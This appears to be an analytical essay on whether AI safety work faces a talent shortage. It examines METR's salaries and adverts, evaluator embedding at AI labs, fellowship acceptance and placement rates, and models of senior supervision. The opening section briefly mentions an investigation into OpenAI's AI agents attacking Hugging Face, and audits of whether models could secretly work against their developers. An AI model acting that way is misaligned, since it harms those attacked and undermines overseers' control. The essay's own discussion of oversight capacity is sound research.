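In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI made the same pledge. Anthropic then gave this access to six people from METR. On 16 November OpenAI made agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to send six people for four months, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

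This work takes a lot of labour. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining a single claim about how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. An earlier team of three had only six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate how its AI agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

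If five companies each needed six auditors all year round, they would need roughly 30 people in total. That is less than 3 per cent of McAleese's count for the whole field, but about as many as he counted at METR. The true figure could be several times higher, because Apollo's six auditors will study only whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Auditors also need enough experience to challenge a company's own researchers, so they would mostly come from the senior staff whom other safety employers already find scarce.

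By contrast, Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state House, said that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits, according to the CBS News article *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. He and Irwin's sources may both be right, because they had different audits in mind. Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, which resembles the compliance work accountants already do. The Massachusetts bill would require someone to judge how dangerous a model is, which few accountants can do.

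Each side also has something to gain. Didech needed other legislators to believe that companies could comply with his bill. Frazier teaches some of the skills that auditors need. AVERI campaigns for audits and, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, was raising money for a staff of 14. Its founder, Miles Brundage, and more than 30 co-authors have proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is roughly today's limited outside testing, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. The size of the auditor shortage depends greatly on which level is required.

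More auditors would not remove every obstacle. Krywko argued in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who investigated OpenAI, admitted that the field lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together. A larger team would also face the same limits on access. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI would choose which employees Apollo's team could interview and could withhold information for reasons such as security.

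Much of the expected shortage also lies in the future. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, and the Massachusetts bill had not become law by mid-November. Irwin did not report how many funded auditing posts were vacant. Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress, told Irwin that she was working on a federal bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there were enough independent auditors. That would give people time to train, making a lasting shortage less likely than one in the first few years.

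### From opinions to vacancies

In earlier surveys, between about 2017 and 2019, 80,000 Hours tried to express the need for staff as a sum of money. It asked leaders of effective altruism organisations, some of which worked on AI safety, how much money they would need in return for losing a typical recent hire for three years. Many named sums far above the person's salary, which seemed to show that the movement needed people much more than donations.

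The question drew criticism because the value of someone already in a job differs from the value of one more applicant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation's new researcher does work worth $1 million over three years and that the runner-up would have done $900,000 worth. A leader who imagines leaving the job unfilled will answer $1 million, while one who imagines hiring the runner-up will answer $100,000 plus the cost of replacing the researcher. Neither figure measures the value of an extra applicant, which could be close to nothing if that person would have come tenth. The leaders also risked nothing by naming a high figure. If they had really valued another such hire at several times the salary, they could have offered more pay or hired faster, unless something else stood in the way.

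MATS avoided this problem by interviewing employers about the kinds of people they wanted and why they turned others away. A count of vacancies would not have shown that employers rely on the word of trusted colleagues, or that some large organisations could not get approval for posts they had the capacity to fill.

But employers can describe only the needs of organisations that already exist. A reader of the 2024 study compared asking employers how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector with a new idea may do the most good by starting an organisation. Employers also know little about people who never apply, or who give up after several rejections. And a manager who wants 50 more Iterators may have the money to hire only two.

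Labour researchers have met these problems in other industries. In 2015 Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School reviewed claims, many of them from employers' associations, that American workers lacked the skills employers needed. He found very little evidence for the claims and concluded that the more persistent problem was workers having more education than their jobs required. His conclusion does not carry over directly to AI safety, which needs rare specialists rather than better schooling in general. But an employer can sincerely complain about applicants when the real trouble is low pay or an unwillingness to train, so his objection to relying on employers' complaints still applies.

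Andrew Weaver and Paul Osterman's 2017 survey of American manufacturers asked which skills a plant's main production jobs required and whether the plant had long-term vacancies. Most plants showed no sign of hiring trouble. Among the rest, long-term vacancies were more common where jobs demanded advanced reading or mathematics, but not where they demanded computer skills. Because Weaver and Osterman asked about skills and vacancies separately, they could test which skills were hard to find instead of relying on managers' opinions.

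A similar survey could ask each AI safety employer about the last post it had money to fill. It could collect the figures Hira wanted on hiring times and accepted offers, and the number of applicants who met the standard. If a group had advertised for a senior supervisor for six months at a competitive salary and three candidates had turned down the job, that would be good evidence of a shortage.

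## What do pay, vacancies and job applications show?

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, has made the clearest recent claim by a safety employer that it has money but cannot find people. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funding. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its job adverts and a report to its donors allow a partial check on her claim.

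### Money without staff

Barnes's statement about money is credible. According to Business Standard, METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. If each of its 35 employees cost $500,000 a year in salary and benefits, which is only a guess, $71 million would pay them for about four years. Other costs would shorten that, but METR could clearly afford more staff. A non-profit that relies on donors also has little to gain from playing down its need for money, though it does gain from publicity for its vacancies.

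*年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's fuller account of the interview, shows that METR's staff made two different claims. Barnes said that she would like a team many times larger and could raise the money for it, but that the supply of talent held METR back. This comes close to a shortage in the strict sense. The other claim was about unmet need. Barnes said that there was far more work than METR could cover, and that a sensible society would spend a larger share of its AI investment on governance and safety testing. Her colleague Neev Parikh said he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people.

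In *The situation we are in*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom quotes another statement by Barnes, who called METR and similar groups "woefully under-resourced". She listed benchmarks they could not build fast enough and assessments that companies and governments had requested. An organisation can fall behind like this for lack of money as easily as for lack of people, so the quotation adds little to the claim about hiring.

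METR had given its donors a more positive account of hiring in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. It attributed a series of hires to "strong interest from candidates" and its donors' generosity. It had recruited researchers from top PhD programmes, moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs, and hired an experienced chief operating officer, the kind of senior role that other safety organisations struggle to fill.

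Each account suited its audience, since donors like to see their money used to hire staff and possible applicants like to hear that METR needs them. Both could still be true, because METR may have found good recent graduates but too few people who can work without much supervision.

Staff growth slightly favours Barnes. McAleese counted 31 FTEs at METR in September 2025, so a staff of 35 in August 2026 would mean growth of 13 per cent in about a year. He estimates that technical safety work as a whole grows by 21 per cent a year. But if he overcounted METR's staff by only two, METR grew as fast as the field.

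### Rising pay

In about 2024 METR advertised for research scientists. It advertised separately for research engineers, who would build and run its tests. In March 2026 it was using a single advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, for several research roles. By June METR (2026) had raised the salary range in what appears to be the same advert, and was also looking for an engineer to manage its cloud computing.

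| Date | Role | Advertised base salary |
|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–$365,000 |
| About 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| March 2026 | Researchers and the leader of a research team | $250,000–$450,000 |
| June 2026 | Mainly people to run and improve evaluations | $285,548–$503,116 |
| June 2026 | Cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548–$428,581 |

The lower end of the pay range rose by 58 per cent between the research scientist advert and the one from March 2026, and the upper end rose by 23 per cent, but the jobs were different. The earlier advert required a major role in at least one machine-learning project. The later one also covered a team leader post, which required experience of hiring and developing researchers.

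By June METR was recruiting mainly for its evaluation team, and it described the job as much more about execution and software engineering than research science. The best match among the older adverts is therefore the one for research engineers. The lower end of the pay range was 59 per cent higher than in that advert, and the upper end was 20 per cent higher. The midpoint rose by about a third in both comparisons, or between 11 and 16 per cent a year before inflation, depending on when METR wrote the undated older adverts.

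These are large increases, but advertised ranges don't show what people actually earn. The lower end may have risen so much because METR stopped considering juniors for these posts, in which case the same person might not earn much more than before. METR also offered to consider paying very experienced and exceptional researchers much more than the upper end, so a rigid pay scale is unlikely to explain its trouble hiring.

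### Safety researchers or engineers in general?

Blank and Stigler's test requires a comparison with similar workers, but METR's pay policy makes that comparison hard to interpret. METR's *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". An older METR form for general enquiries promised only pay competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, excluding shares. If METR sets its salaries by what the AI companies pay, they will rise whenever those companies compete harder for engineers of any kind, a spillover that Arrow's model of linked markets predicts. METR's pay would then keep pace with the companies' pay whether or not safety researchers were scarce.

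The cloud engineer's salary also suggests that most of METR's advertised pay is the going rate for an experienced engineer in the area. METR wanted at least eight years' experience of cloud infrastructure and listed familiarity with AI safety only as a bonus. Yet the salary range started at the same $285,548 as the evaluation team's, and its upper end was only 15 per cent lower.

Even the post that paid up to $503,000, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, did not require a background in safety research. In August, it listed strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail as required skills, and an understanding of research ideas and priorities as desirable. If METR struggled to fill such a post, that would be weak evidence of a shortage of safety researchers, and training more people in safety research might do little to help.

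Base salaries also leave out much of what AI companies offer. According to 金融界's account of the Business Insider interview, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that METR's salaries were close to the companies' but came without shares. If a company paid an engineer $400,000 in salary and another $300,000 a year in shares, she would give up three-sevenths of her income by moving to METR at the same salary.

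Painter thought that clear regulation might persuade more company employees to join METR, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, many qualified people already exist and work elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that METR lacks talent, unless "talent" means people who are both able to do the job and willing to do it on METR's terms. Hiring them could also leave gaps in their current teams. The field gains a person when an engineer joins METR from a commercial product team, but not when the engineer comes from a company's safety team.

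A better test would compare pay, including shares, for safety jobs and capabilities jobs (which make models more powerful) at the same company and level of seniority. OpenAI and Anthropic employ both kinds of staff. If safety pay rose faster, safety skills would probably be getting scarcer, but if both rose together, the likely cause would be competition for all machine-learning staff. Pay at the UK's AI Security Institute would be a poorer guide, since government pay scales may hold it down.

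### Counting vacancies from adverts

Adverts are a poor guide to the number of vacancies. In June 2026 METR's recruitment page had two named posts, plus a form for people interested in working there in future. Two posts would equal about 6 per cent of its staff, but METR could hire several people through one advert. One of the two, for research, had replaced separate adverts for research engineers, machine-learning researchers and team leaders. A job board that counts adverts would have recorded that merger as a fall from three vacancies to one, even if METR wanted as many people as before. It could also have counted the general form as a vacancy when no post existed.

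The security adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board can show which skills employers mention. But counting them won't accurately measure how many people employers want if one advert covers five jobs and another covers one.

The length of time an advert stays up is also an unreliable sign of a shortage. A job site's copy of METR's advert for a *Member of Technical Staff* gives its posting date as 10 March 2026, and it was still up 94 days later, on 12 June. METR hired researchers during those months and may have left the advert open to find more, so the long posting is weaker evidence of trouble hiring than it might be for an ordinary vacancy. Measuring how long a post takes to fill would require the date METR approved each job and the date someone accepted it.

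The adverts are better evidence that METR's demand for staff was growing. In August METR wrote that it needed to run many more evaluations than ever before, and that its tests were not yet fast or reliable enough to play a formal part in regulation. Later that month it was also recruiting a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, having begun to place researchers inside AI companies to investigate incidents. It later sent six people to Anthropic, equivalent to about 17 per cent of its August staff. METR therefore fits Arrow and Capron's account of a dynamic shortage, but so would any successful organisation that grew quickly and hired carefully.

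### Applications and hiring standards

Applications are the main sign of how many people want to enter the field. METR told its donors that interest was strong but gave no number. When it merged its research roles, it told earlier applicants that they did not need to reapply, so it already had a pool of candidates.

Employers' policies increase the number of applicants. METR encourages people to apply even if they seem an imperfect fit, because it would rather read more applications than miss a promising candidate. This makes sense for METR, which loses little by rejecting someone at an early stage, but applicants bear more of the burden. If twice as many people apply for the same number of jobs, the average applicant's chance of success halves.

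The later stages demand much more of applicants. METR's process can include a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for work tests and trials and covers travel, which makes the process fairer to people without savings. It warns people who only fill in the general form that it may not look at their details for some time, does not expect to reply unless it sees a possible fit, and might get in touch as much as a year later. An applicant who hears nothing therefore cannot tell whether METR judged them unsuitable or has not yet read the form.

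People who are ignored or rejected by several employers have good evidence about their own chances. They may also reasonably conclude that the field has too many applicants, but they can't tell from their experience how many of the others could have done the work.

Employers facing a general shortage tend to lower their standards, and METR's adverts show little sign of that. Around 2024, it asked research engineers for substantial experience in Python programming or machine-learning engineering, and some experience with language models. In June 2026, it wanted people who could lead large projects from start to finish and influence how the whole organisation wrote software. Adverts often describe an ideal candidate nobody expects to find, and METR did hire new PhD graduates. Still, higher pay and higher requirements together look more like a search for a few unusually capable people than a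 general shortage of staff.

METR's rules on location also seem to have become stricter. An advert from about April 2025 stated a preference for people in Berkeley but allowed hybrid or remote work. In 2026 METR told applicants that technical staff worked in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and asked them to say if this was a problem. An employer desperate for staff would more likely have relaxed its rules. METR may have had good reasons, since close teamwork is easier in an office and some of its work involves companies' confidential information. But the rule excludes people who will not move to one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

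### How 300 applicants can leave a post unfilled

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a job can attract many applicants and still go unfilled. Suppose 300 people apply for one post and only two of them could do it well. The employer screens CVs, then sets a work test, then runs a trial. Each stage lets through 80 per cent of the able candidates and 10 per cent of the others, and a candidate's result at one stage does not affect the next.

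An able candidate then has a 51 per cent chance of passing all three stages (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If half of those offered the job decline, each of the two able candidates has about a 26 per cent chance of both passing and accepting. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.744², or 45 per cent, so the employer will more often than not hire neither.

| Change to the example | Chance that an able candidate passes and accepts |
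|---|---|
| No change | 45% |
| 600 applicants, of whom still only two are able | 45% |
| A fourth stage like the other three | 37% |
| Each stage lets through 95% of able candidates | 67% |
| Every offer accepted | 76% |
| Ten able people among the 300 applicants | 95% |

Only the last change requires a larger number of qualified applicants. The total number of applicants hardly matters in itself, and an employer could nearly achieve the other changes by improving its tests or making a more attractive offer.

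The fourth stage shows why fear of a bad hire can keep a post empty. With three stages, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the 298 unsuitable candidates gets through. A fourth stage cuts that chance to 3 per cent, but it also rejects more of the able candidates. The extra stage may be worthwhile for an organisation like METR, whose reputation depends on accurate results and whose staff work with companies and regulators. A small team also finds it harder to support someone who needs constant help.

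Screening applicants takes up the time of the kind of people an employer is short of. In spring 2025 METR had a technical team of about 12. If one of them had to supervise each two-day trial, ten trials would have taken about a month of one person's work. To reduce this burden, METR had advertised for its first dedicated recruiter in late 2024, at $150,000 to $200,000 (*Technical Recruiter*). A recruiter can organise candidates and reject obvious mismatches, but probably cannot judge whether an experiment is well designed.

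Nationality matters less at METR than at many employers. Skilled foreigners often need an H-1B visa to work in the United States, and a lottery decides which companies can get one. Non-profits such as METR can avoid the lottery, and METR tells applicants for technical jobs that it can probably sponsor them, though it is less hopeful about other roles. But better screening or pay would not let an employer consider an able foreigner for a policy job that requires a particular citizenship or a security clearance.

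### Telling the explanations apart

Most employers could tell which explanation applies to them from their own hiring records, as long as they noted how far each candidate got and the reason for each refusal.

| If the main cause is | The records should show |
|---|---|
| Too few able applicants | Most people fail the first work test by a wide margin |
| Poor screening | Assessors disagree about the same people, and rejected candidates do well in similar jobs elsewhere |
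| Fear of a bad hire | Many people pass the tests but few receive an offer |
| Pay | Candidates turn down offers for jobs with higher total pay |
| Location | Good candidates withdraw over the move, and similar remote jobs fill faster |
| Nationality rules | The employer excludes able people before it tests them |

Poor screening is the hardest cause to detect. An employer could ask its staff to take the same work test as applicants, without their names attached. If some of its best researchers failed, the test would be rejecting the kind of people the employer wants.

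METR could also compare the candidates it attracted while it allowed remote work with those it attracted after it asked for regular attendance in Berkeley. It could make a similar comparison for pay, because it raised the lower end of its advertised range by 14 per cent and the upper end by 12 per cent between March and June 2026. If more people with the same test results accepted its offers after the rise, pay had been part of the problem. If hardly anyone passed the tests before or after the rise, Barnes's explanation would look much stronger.

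## What do the training programmes' figures show?

Employers keep their hiring records private, but training programmes publish figures about themselves. These show many applicants for every place and a high proportion of participants going on to work in the field. The figures cannot all be right at face value, because they imply that fellowships send several times as many people into the field each year as it seems to add.

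### From course to job

Newcomers often begin with an online course, such as one from BlueDot Impact. SPAR lets people work remotely on a research project with a mentor, and ARENA teaches engineers technical skills at a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London. The next step is usually a full-time fellowship. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists MATS as lasting 12 weeks and paying $1,250 a week, and Astra as lasting five months and paying $8,400 a month. MATS fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and more than 80 per cent of them get it.

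The programmes have grown quickly. Kidd told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that the first MATS cohort was five people from the reading course that later became BlueDot. MATS now takes about 120 at a time, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. AI companies have also started their own fellowships. Anthropic planned a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 40 per cent of the first cohort later joined the company, according to a copy of its *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* page. OpenAI began a pilot in September 2026.

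In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that only 12.4 per cent had previously done another fellowship. The true share may be higher, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

### Applications and empty places

MATS once accepted about 15 per cent of applicants, according to Kidd. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of what appears to be MATS's own application data, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, or about 5 per cent. Larkin cites an online guide that gives acceptance rates of about 1.6 per cent for the Anthropic programme, from more than 2,000 applications, and about 20 per cent for part-time remote programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports rates below 3 per cent for many fellowships. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate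 Fellowship*, written by organisers, describes rates under 5 per cent as very common.

These rates exaggerate how hard it is to get into at least one fellowship, because people apply to several. If someone applied to ten programmes with a 3 per cent chance at each, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one offer would be 26 per cent. The chance will be lower for a weak applicant and much higher for a strong one. Applying to several programmes also takes less time than it might seem. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its author spent 22 hours on the MATS application, including 13 on questions from individual mentors, but could reuse many of the general answers elsewhere.

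Despite having so many applicants, many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Someone who had rated hundreds of candidates for such programmes, including ML4Good, gave a possible explanation in a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), a review of 17 programmes. In the commenter's example, a programme with room for 25 people receives 100 applications, finds that 15 meet a fixed standard, and runs the course for those 15.

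If many programmes work this way, the number of people they train is limited by how many applicants meet the standard, not by money or the number of places. That would support the view that the field lacks able people more than willing ones. But Kidd describes another possible cause of empty places. At MATS, unpaid mentors choose the fellows, and the best mentors will work only with the strongest candidates, so a place can stay empty because one mentor liked none of the people who applied to work with them.

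The standard itself may also be inaccurate. According to *MATS fellow selection*, information in the applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Part of this weakness is a statistical effect, because MATS has ratings only for the people it accepted, who are more alike than the whole applicant pool. Even so, programmes that leave places empty because of such scores probably reject some people who would have done well.

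### How many fellows find work in the field?

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it had trained 446 fellows and said about 80 per cent of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the same rate for people who took part before 2025. By September 2026, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* counted 631 participants and gave the share as 75 per cent. Recent fellows may be finding it harder to get jobs, or may have had less time to look.

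Clay also arrived at about 80 per cent across all nine fellowships. He calls this result directional because he produced it quickly with AI tools and his own judgement. His figure is only partly independent of MATS's, since a third of his profiles are from MATS.

The most serious problem with Clay's figure is that, by his estimate, his profiles cover only between a third and a half of all alumni. If they cover half, and 80 per cent of the people profiled work in the field, the true rate could be anywhere from 40 per cent (if none of the others do) to 90 per cent (if all of them do). If half of the missing alumni work in the field, the rate is 65 per cent when the profiles cover half of all alumni and 60 per cent when they cover a third.

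The missing alumni probably do worse than the rest. Someone who has left AI safety has less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn or answer its survey. Generation's *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit* describes the same problem at a job-training charity, whose unemployed graduates were less likely to respond. When Generation began counting the last known status of graduates it had lost touch with, its six-month placement rate fell from 81 to 77 per cent. The fall was small partly because at least 93 per cent of the graduates it contacted in the first year completed its surveys. At MATS, 46 per cent of alumni answered the 2024 survey, according to Thomas-Walters, and most of the 17 programmes she reviewed publish no response rate.

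A later MATS survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go* (2026), from the same unsigned analysis, warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound. Its table also lists 94 per cent of one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at leading AI companies. These figures deserve little weight, because both can be true only if the two categories overlap almost completely.

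Programmes also differ in what they count as success. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and told a reader that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He estimated that about 4.5 per cent of the fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some people would count these fellows as successes, while others would consider their work harmful if it helps to make models more powerful. BlueDot claims that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role. Even the term "safety fellow" is becoming vague, since the Anthropic programme now has tracks in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

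A placement rate also depends on when it is measured. A MATS fellow who gets the longest extension is still on MATS funding a year after the main programme, so a rate that counted such fellows as placed would partly measure how much research MATS itself pays for.

Some of the highest rates appear in advertisements. LASR Labs, a London fellowship, gives 90 per cent in recruitment posts, and the Talos fellowship gives 70 per cent (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Both programmes benefit from high rates, and Thomas-Walters found no full report from either that would let readers check the figures.

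Adding up the programmes' figures also counts repeat participants more than once. In Clay's data, 21.5 per cent of fellows had done more than one fellowship, and 11.1 per cent had done another one afterwards. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20.2 per cent went on to another. A second fellowship can be worthwhile, because each lasts about three months and some people need six months of support to change careers. But if someone completes two fellowships and then finds a job, both programmes can count the placement, although only one post has been filled.

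### Would they have entered anyway?

Even a perfect placement rate would not show a programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. Fellowships choose people who are already able and keen to work on AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside evaluation from Holton and Yagudin, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Thomas-Walters notes that they warned the camp's apparent successes might have happened without it. None of the 17 programmes in her review has published a comparison with similar people who did not take part.

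MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 to estimate its effect, and 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Fourteen per cent of alumni said MATS had brought publication forward by one to six months, and 10 per cent said by more than six. These groups may overlap with the 78 per cent. Kidd also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he leads, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought his group's research programme would probably have come about anyway, but at least a year later.

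The 78 per cent figure is weak evidence. It combines "possibly" and "probably" answers, more than half of the alumni did not respond, and people are poor judges of how their lives would otherwise have gone. It also concerns publications, and someone could have entered the field without publishing that paper. Thomas-Walters points out that 30 per cent of alumni said in the same survey that they would have taken part without any stipend. Such committed people are the most likely to have found another route into the field.

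The founders' testimony is more persuasive because they can point to specific people they met through MATS. But MATS chose which founders to quote, and a few successes cannot show how much the programme helps a typical fellow. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but has never published the results.

In reply to the review, Kidd said that MATS mainly aims to get people into safety careers faster. He argued that the strongest applicants would take a job at an established safety organisation if they had an offer, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige. This is a reasonable defence, but it implies a smaller effect than the placement rate suggests. If a programme places 200 people a year and each would otherwise have entered a year later, the field is 200 people larger at any given time than it would have been without the programme, but that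 difference does not grow by another 200 every year.

The programme also has to find people whom employers could not easily replace. As in the 80,000 Hours surveys, much depends on the runner-up. If METR's second choice would have done a fellow's job equally well, the field grows only if that person also finds safety work. A commenter on the review pointed out that even then, the fellowship has saved METR some of the work of screening candidates. How much a placement adds therefore depends on how scarce able applicants already were, so a programme can't use its placements to prove that they were scarce.

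### Do the numbers fit together?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. If 80 per cent found safety work, they would fill 1,600 to 2,000 posts. McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs and estimated growth of 21 per cent a year, or about 127 net new posts. Doubling his headcount to allow for people he may have missed gives about 250 new posts. The fellows would still need six to eight times that many, even if nobody entered the field by another route. With 250 posts, only 10 to 12.5 per cent of the fellows could find one.

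At least one of the inputs must be badly wrong. The table starts from the doubled headcount of 1,208 and shows how far generous corrections would close the gap. The 10 per cent departure rate and 40 per cent growth rate are illustrative assumptions.

| Correction | Openings per year | Fellows needing a post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 1,600–2,000 |
| 10% of staff leave each year and need replacing | 370 | 1,600–2,000 |
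| The field grows by 40% a year | 480 | 1,600–2,000 |
| Count only people who do not go on to another fellowship | 250 | 1,420–1,780 |
| The true placement rate is 60% | 250 | 1,200–1,500 |
| All four together | 600 | 1,070–1,330 |

McAleese's growth rate is probably too low, because his method leaves out hiring by existing organisations. MATS's own figures also suggest this. Three cohorts of 120 make 360 fellows a year, and placing 75 per cent of them would take 270 posts, more than the 250 available to everyone. If growth is the main error, the field is expanding much faster than he estimated and can absorb most of its fellows, so their large number would not be evidence of a surplus.

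Different definitions of the field could also explain much of the gap. McAleese counted staff at specialised organisations and teams, while a fellowship may count doctoral students, researchers who live on grants and engineers who do some safety work at a large company. The fellowship's placement rate would then be accurate by its own definition, but it would not measure how many funded posts employers had filled.

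The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows rests on unpublished data and is hard to reach by adding up the best-known programmes. MATS accounts for 360, LASR for only 12 to 16 per cohort, and ARENA, if it counts as a fellowship, for about 30. If the estimate is right, well over 1,000 fellows must come from other programmes, many of them probably short, remote or part-time. Most fellows would then be attending programmes quite unlike the ones whose placement rates are known. If the estimate is too high, fewer people are looking for work than it implies.

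This makes the 80 per cent rate the least reliable input. It describes several hundred alumni of selective fellowships, most of whom entered the field when it was smaller and had fewer job seekers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* itself says the average for all fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80 per cent, and gives reasons to expect a lower rate, especially from short and remote programmes. Even if fellows are only taking longer to find jobs, the rate would not hold up for long, because those still looking in 2027 will compete with the next year's fellows.

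The most likely explanation is that the field is growing faster than 21 per cent and that far fewer than 80 per cent of all fellows find a funded safety job. If so, employers are not short of people who have just finished a fellowship, but this check cannot detect a shortage of experienced researchers.

### How to measure a programme's effect

Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission line with those who scored just below it. If scores are as noisy as they seem, the two groups should be about equally able, and any large difference in their later careers would be due to the programme. She suggests checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and who has published. Much of this information is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study would not depend on survey replies. LinkedIn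 alone would not be enough, though, as the missing profiles in Clay's data show. Programmes would also need consent from past applicants, or another legal basis for using their data.

MATS has no single cutoff of this kind. In summer 2026, an automated score selected about 600 applicants for the last stage, where mentors ranked them. Applicants near the bottom of the 600 almost never got a place, so those just above the score cutoff had nearly the same chance of becoming fellows as those just below it. It would be better to compare the last people to receive offers with the 63 on the waiting list. Waitlisted applicants who got in only because someone else declined would be especially informative.

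The main difficulty is the small number of participants. If half of the people who narrowly missed a place work in the field 18 months later, a study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent among fellows, at the usual level of statistical significance. With 63 in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 24 percentage points or more, and a full regression discontinuity would need still more people. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data from several programmes, because a small study could easily miss a worthwhile effect, and donors might wrongly conclude that the programme had failed.

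Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship. Comparing MATS fellows with rejected applicants who joined Astra would measure the advantage of MATS over Astra, which could be close to zero even if both programmes were very useful. The researchers would have to record what each rejected applicant did next.

The method estimates the effect only on borderline applicants. Readers of the review objected that a programme's value may come mostly from its best few fellows, who are never borderline applicants. Thomas-Walters answered that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, but the borderline estimate is still the right one for a donor deciding whether to pay for ten more places.

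A lottery among good applicants would give stronger evidence. Kidd objected that MATS relies on volunteer mentors who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers too long when advanced AI may be only a few years away. His objection hardly applies to a study of past applicants, which would not affect current cohorts. But a programme that analysed its own records could publish only favourable results. To prevent this, it could publish its definitions and planned analysis beforehand, and have the outcomes judged by someone who does not know which applicants were admitted.

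None of these designs can establish whether an employer would have found someone equally good without the programme. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they take on a fellow, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied.

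## Which input is scarcest: researchers, supervisors, managers or money?

Fellowships seem to train more junior researchers than employers take on, so something other than a lack of willing juniors must be limiting the field. People in the field variously blame a lack of supervisors, managers, operations staff, founders, grantmakers or money. One way to compare these explanations is to estimate how much research one more person in each role, or more money, would add. Technical research groups probably most need experienced researchers who can supervise others. The scarcest input is different for large companies, outside evaluators and projects that the main donor won't fund.

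### A model of supervision

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, who can each supervise three juniors, and 500 juniors who want to work in it (these numbers are invented). The field can use only 300 of the juniors, so recruiting more of them would not increase its output. Adding one senior would add four workers, because she could supervise three of the juniors who were waiting. If supervising each junior takes a fifth of her time, she has two-fifths left for her own research, and the field gains 3.4 researchers' worth of work.

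If only 250 juniors were available, 50 places would be empty, so an extra junior would add one worker and an extra senior would add only herself. A shortage of supervisors therefore limits hiring only while capable juniors are waiting. The number of applicants suggests that many are, but the empty places at some fellowships suggest that fewer meet the standard than the totals imply. The model also assumes that employers have money. At $400,000 for a senior and $200,000 for each of three juniors, the four workers cost $1 million a year, and a group without that money gains nothing by finding the senior.

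If 10 per cent of juniors become seniors each year and nobody leaves, the field gains 30 seniors in the first year and can supervise 390 juniors instead of 300. It can take on 120 newcomers, 30 to replace the juniors who moved up and 90 to fill the new places. Capacity grows by 30 per cent a year, but this rate depends heavily on how many juniors each senior supervises and how many seniors leave.

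| Juniors per senior | Places for juniors now | Yearly growth if no seniors leave | If 10% leave | If 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 300 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 500 | 50% | 40% | 30% |

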